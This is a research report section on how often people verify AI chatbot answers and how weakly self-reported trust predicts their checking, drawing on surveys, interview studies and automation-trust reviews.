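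## Surveys and interviews: what people say, and how well it predicts what they do

Surveys collect far less information about each person than a court case does, often just a few ticked boxes, but they cover enough people to show how common an attitude is. They are less reliable for showing whether the attitude explains anyone's behaviour, because people may misreport what they did, and even those who report it accurately may be wrong about why they did it.

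### How often people say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 39 said they never verified its answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 said they sometimes did. Most often they looked for more information online, reviewed the AI's sources or read what other people had written about the topic.

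Users seemed less careful in *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey that the security software company F-Secure ran in the US and the UK in April 2026. Of the roughly 1,100 chatbot users who responded, 29.9% said they checked answers regularly, 34.6% only sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. In *Artificial intelligence is becoming more common in everyday life* (2026), a survey for Finland's national communications agency, Traficom, 77% of people who used AI at work or in their studies said they verified its information against another source.

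The figures differ partly because the surveys asked different questions. Warren and colleagues listed seven possible steps, including discussing the topic with a friend, so someone who occasionally took any one of them seems to have counted as checking. F-Secure says its question was about answers that sound confident. The Finnish figure leaves out people who use AI only in their free time, who may have less to lose from a mistake.

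All of these results are consistent with the low click rates in the browsing records. Suppose 95 out of 100 users sometimes check answers, and each of those 95 checks one answer in 20. If all 100 users receive the same number of answers, together they check fewer than 5% of the answers.

People may also remember being more careful than they were. About nine in ten of F-Secure's users said checking was mainly their responsibility, which gives them a reason to report doing it. In the experiment on hedging phrases, participants reported reading links about twice as often as they opened one.

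### The reasons people choose from a list

F-Secure also asked users what stopped them from checking and let them choose more than one reason. The last column of the table matches each reason to the explanations given earlier.

| What stops users from checking | Share who chose it | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable source to check against | 37.5% | Doubt that checking helps |
| The answer already looks good enough | 34.4% | Perceived completeness or trust |
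| Checking takes too long | 19.2% | Cost of checking |
| Not knowing how to check | 15.4% | Doubt that checking helps |

Another 25.6% said they could check easily. The second row resembles the satisfaction that some of the 21 non-checkers described in the medical experiment, so they are not the only people who give that reason. But the most common obstacle in this survey is unlikely to have come up in that experiment, because every answer there had links and a search panel beside it. The published options did not include trust, so we can't tell from the survey whether it is more or less common than the other reasons.

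In a separate question, 47.3% agreed that if a response sounds right, they don't question it further. This was more than twice the share for any other option, and three in five of those who chose it chose nothing else. F-Secure interprets this as satisficing, or stopping as soon as something is good enough. But an answer can "sound right" because it is smoothly written, because it comes from a trusted AI, or because it agrees with what the user already knows, which is a sensible but limited test.

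Warren and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with several statements on a scale of 1 to 5. "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise" averaged 3.10, and "Fact-checking AI responses takes too much time" averaged 2.92. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, but the answers were widely spread, so many people must have agreed and many disagreed. The averages may therefore not describe a typical user who is half trusting and half sceptical.

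People were more positive about their own judgement, with about 79% at least moderately confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses. But in the later experiment by the same researchers, a similar sample of users rated right and wrong answers as almost equally accurate. People who overestimate their ability to spot errors have little reason to check a source, even if they don't especially trust the AI.

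F-Secure found that 41.4% of people who used AI for many kinds of task rarely or never checked its answers, compared with 25.8% of people who used it only for certain tasks. Using AI widely may lead people to form a general impression that the tool is fine and apply it to every answer, which would be close to blind trust. But F-Secure points out that people who seldom checked may have been more comfortable using AI for everything in the first place.

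### People who expect errors and carry on

Few people say they trust AI summaries a lot. In August 2025, 53% of Americans who had seen AI summaries in search results had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot, and 46% had little or no trust, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Yet in February 2026, six in ten American adults said they read such summaries, according to Pew's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*.

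In the browsing records, people clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of pages with a summary. Unless the 6% with a lot of trust do nearly all the searching, many of those who don't click must have moderate or low trust. Some of them may look further without clicking. In Morning Consult's *Americans Can't Look Away From AI Summaries* (2025), only one in ten adults said they read the summary and never scroll down to the other results.

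Convenience may explain why people use AI answers they distrust. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes 20 interviews that Northwestern University's Generative AI in the Newsroom initiative conducted about news. All 20 people preferred asking an AI to going directly to a news publisher. "They know the answers they are getting are not perfect," said Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, but for most purposes they found the convenience worth it. They still turned to established news outlets for important stories.

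The Center for News, Technology, and Innovation interviewed 53 people and found a similar preference. The interviewees liked being able to tailor the information to their interests, and regarded chatbots as a supplement to news reporting. Both studies interviewed too few people to represent news readers in general, but they were independent, so their agreement makes the finding more credible.

These people resemble Frank, who doubted the answer about the passport office but had little to lose. They know that errors occur and accept some in exchange for speed. This is an alternative to blind trust as an explanation for not checking. If it is right, reminding people that AI makes mistakes will change very little.

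Someone who expects AI to make errors can still ignore evidence about a particular answer. The interviews CJR describes cover readers' general attitudes, so they don't show how those readers would react to a warning about one answer.

Some interviewees may also have trusted the AI more than they realised. They scanned the citations for names such as CNN, often without opening the links, and one described this as "a transitive property", meaning that trust in CNN carried over to the AI. This trust is justified only if the AI represents CNN correctly. In an experiment by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, chatbots misattributed quotations and made up links.

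Participants in the Northwestern study also liked AI for giving them comprehensive information efficiently. But many publishers have tried to stop AI companies from collecting their articles, and readers may not realise what is missing as a result. When answers seem complete, people can underestimate what they are giving up, which reinforces a trade-off they think they are making knowingly.

### What people mean by trust

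For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025), 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, described how hallucinations (false but plausible-sounding statements by a language model) had affected their trust. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% significantly.

Unchanged trust is not necessarily blind trust, because a person who already expected mistakes has no reason to change her mind after seeing one. Also, 32% of the users had never knowingly encountered a hallucination or were unsure whether they had. Only six people expressed unrestricted trust. We can't tell from the study how often people accepted errors they never noticed. More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, which would not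 help them spot a well-written error.

One participant described having "Great trust with a healthy degree of skepticism" and said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%". When the information had to be correct, the participant's trust was more like 70% or 80%. These percentages seem to describe willingness to rely on an answer, which depends on both how likely an error is and how serious it would be. They can't be estimates of accuracy, because an answer doesn't become more likely to be right when less depends on it.

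The person who wrote "I trusted the AI" after the medical experiment may have meant that she was fairly sure of the answers, or that a mistake in an online study wouldn't do her much harm. Most of the research uses "trust" in the first sense, while the second is a judgement about the stakes.

"Confidence" is just as ambiguous. In March 2025, Warren and colleagues showed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects, with various marks of high or low confidence. Some interviewees thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview.

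A 23-year-old woman took a high-confidence mark to mean that the AI had already checked its answer: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Her trust would be based on the mark, but she would have misunderstood it, because it may come only from the model's own estimate. She also said that she might not look through sources when she was in a rush, so her reasons for not checking would include both trust and effort.

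Another interviewee, a 17-year-old, said that the confidence mark would tell him "how much research I should put in myself", which is what the designers of such displays hope for. He also said that a wrong answer marked as high-confidence would probably make him stop using AI. But the interviewees were reacting to pictures, and people may not behave as they imagine they would. Many of the people in the Swiss and German survey had already seen an AI give false answers and were still using it.

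Satisfaction can also be high where trust is limited. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people with type 2 diabetes in northern China rated their use of AI for health questions, giving it an average of 8.14 out of 10 for satisfaction and 9.05 for convenience. But they left final decisions to their doctors, and one said that if the AI and the doctor disagreed, "I will always follow the doctor". Many used AI to prepare questions before an appointment.

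This arrangement is sensible if the doubtful claims reach the doctor. But satisfied patients may not raise a claim that seems settled, and some asked the AI about medication without knowing the risks of combining drugs. Seven specialists scored answers from four AI models, and reasoning about medication was one of the weak areas. Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for the way polished language can suggest more authority than the medical content deserves. The patients' ratings don't isolate the effect of language, since fast and convenient answers would also have pleased them.

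### Does trust predict behaviour?

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used AI at work. Participants reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability.

This fits the idea that trust leads people to check less, but the workers reported both their confidence and their critical thinking in the same questionnaire. A worker who remembers accepting a report without much thought might conclude that she was confident in the AI. Critical thinking also included activities other than checking, such as deciding what to ask for and adapting the answer to the task, and nobody recorded whether the workers had looked anything up.

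Research on older kinds of automation compares people's trust with their behavior. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of dependence, which this report calls reliance: using an automated system or following its recommendations. It found a low average correlation between trust and dependence across people. An earlier review, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), put the average at 0.15, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

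Squaring that correlation shows that differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in dependence. If we split people into halves by trust and again by dependence, someone in the more trusting half has only about a 55% chance of being in the half that depends more on the automation, compared with 50% if trust and dependence were unrelated. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a sample of six people and the lowest from a sample of 18, so the extremes could easily be due to chance.

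With a correlation this weak, nobody can infer a person's trust in an AI from how often she follows it, but trust may still affect what she does. The table shows three imaginary people who each use an AI for two subjects and trust it more in one than in the other.

| | Trust, first subject (1 to 10) | Accepts unchecked, first subject | Trust, second subject | Accepts unchecked, second subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
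| Grace, who is always short of time | 3 | 60% | 5 | 80% |
| Hugo, whose job has taught him to check | 5 | 30% | 7 | 50% |
| Iris, who has time but rarely bothers | 7 | 60% | 9 | 80% |

For each of the three people, two extra points of trust go with 20 percentage points more unchecked answers. But if a researcher averages each person's two subjects, Grace has a trust of 4 and accepts 70% of answers unchecked, Hugo has 6 and accepts 40%, and Iris has 8 and accepts 70%. The correlation across the three people is zero because differences in their workloads and habits hide the effect of trust.

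Studies that change the system's reliability come closer to showing what happens when trust changes. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Behaviour also changed with trust in the hedging experiment, where first-person hedges lowered confidence in the AI's answers and raised reported web searches.

People may also follow a recommendation after checking it, so eye movements are a closer measure of checking. Patton calculated an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation, meaning that those who trusted it more tended to monitor it less. However, that average comes from two studies with 41 people in total.

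*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three more experiments. It distinguished trust in how well a system performs, in how it works, and in its designers' purpose. People who trusted the system's performance more looked at the automated task less often, but the other two kinds of trust showed no such relationship. Someone who trusts an AI company's intentions may therefore check answers as often as anyone else.

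Opening a link and reading the page takes much longer than glancing at a gauge. Just one study in Patton's review let people click for more information before accepting a recommendation, and those who trusted the automation more clicked more, with a correlation of 0.35. The study had only 45 participants, and they may have come to trust the automation because the extra information supported it. Still, this measure is the most similar to opening a link, and it does not support the idea that people who trust automation more check it less.

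The choice of questionnaire matters too. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, found that trust scales can reflect two different attitudes that researchers both call trust. This may be one reason some studies find a strong link between trust and behaviour and others find almost none. Among the experiments with AI answers, trust strongly predicted whether people followed wrong answers to trick questions but hardly predicted how long they spent on Google's summaries.

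### Can people say why they did not check?

When a participant in the medical experiment explained not using the links by saying "I trusted the AI," she was describing her attitude and implying that it caused her behavior. She could have trusted the AI but skipped the links for another reason.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, passers-by chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

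Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. They cited studies in which observers who had only read about a situation gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it. Such explanations are often correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one. They are wrong when few people would think of the real cause, such as the position of a pair of stockings.

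"I trusted the AI" is the kind of explanation an observer would give. Researchers could test this by describing the medical experiment to people who did not take part and asking why someone might skip the links. If their guesses matched the participants' comments, the comments would add little to common sense, although they could still be true.

Critics have argued that Nisbett and Wilson went too far. Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objected that many of the experiments expected participants to know about a difference between groups when each person had been in only one group. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), questioned the stocking study. Shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless it seemed worse. If so, they were judging quality, as they said, and position affected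 their choice only by setting the order in which they looked.

Both objections apply to the argument map. A participant who used it could not have known that she would have opened more links without it, so her not mentioning the map is no evidence that it had no effect. Only a comparison between groups can show whether it had one. But she may have accurately reported what she was thinking, for example that the map covered all the important points, even if the map gave her that impression.

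Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on how researchers collect them. People can report fairly well what they are thinking while they do a task, but they are less accurate when researchers ask for their reasons afterwards, because they have to reconstruct what they thought. By this standard, the medical comments are weak evidence because people wrote them at the end.

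Participants could instead think aloud as they read each answer, or say right after reading it whether they had considered opening a link. Some might say the thought never occurred to them. These participants did not decide to skip the check, so they have no reason for skipping it that they could recall later. If researchers ask them for one in a later survey, they may give the obvious answer, that they trusted the AI.
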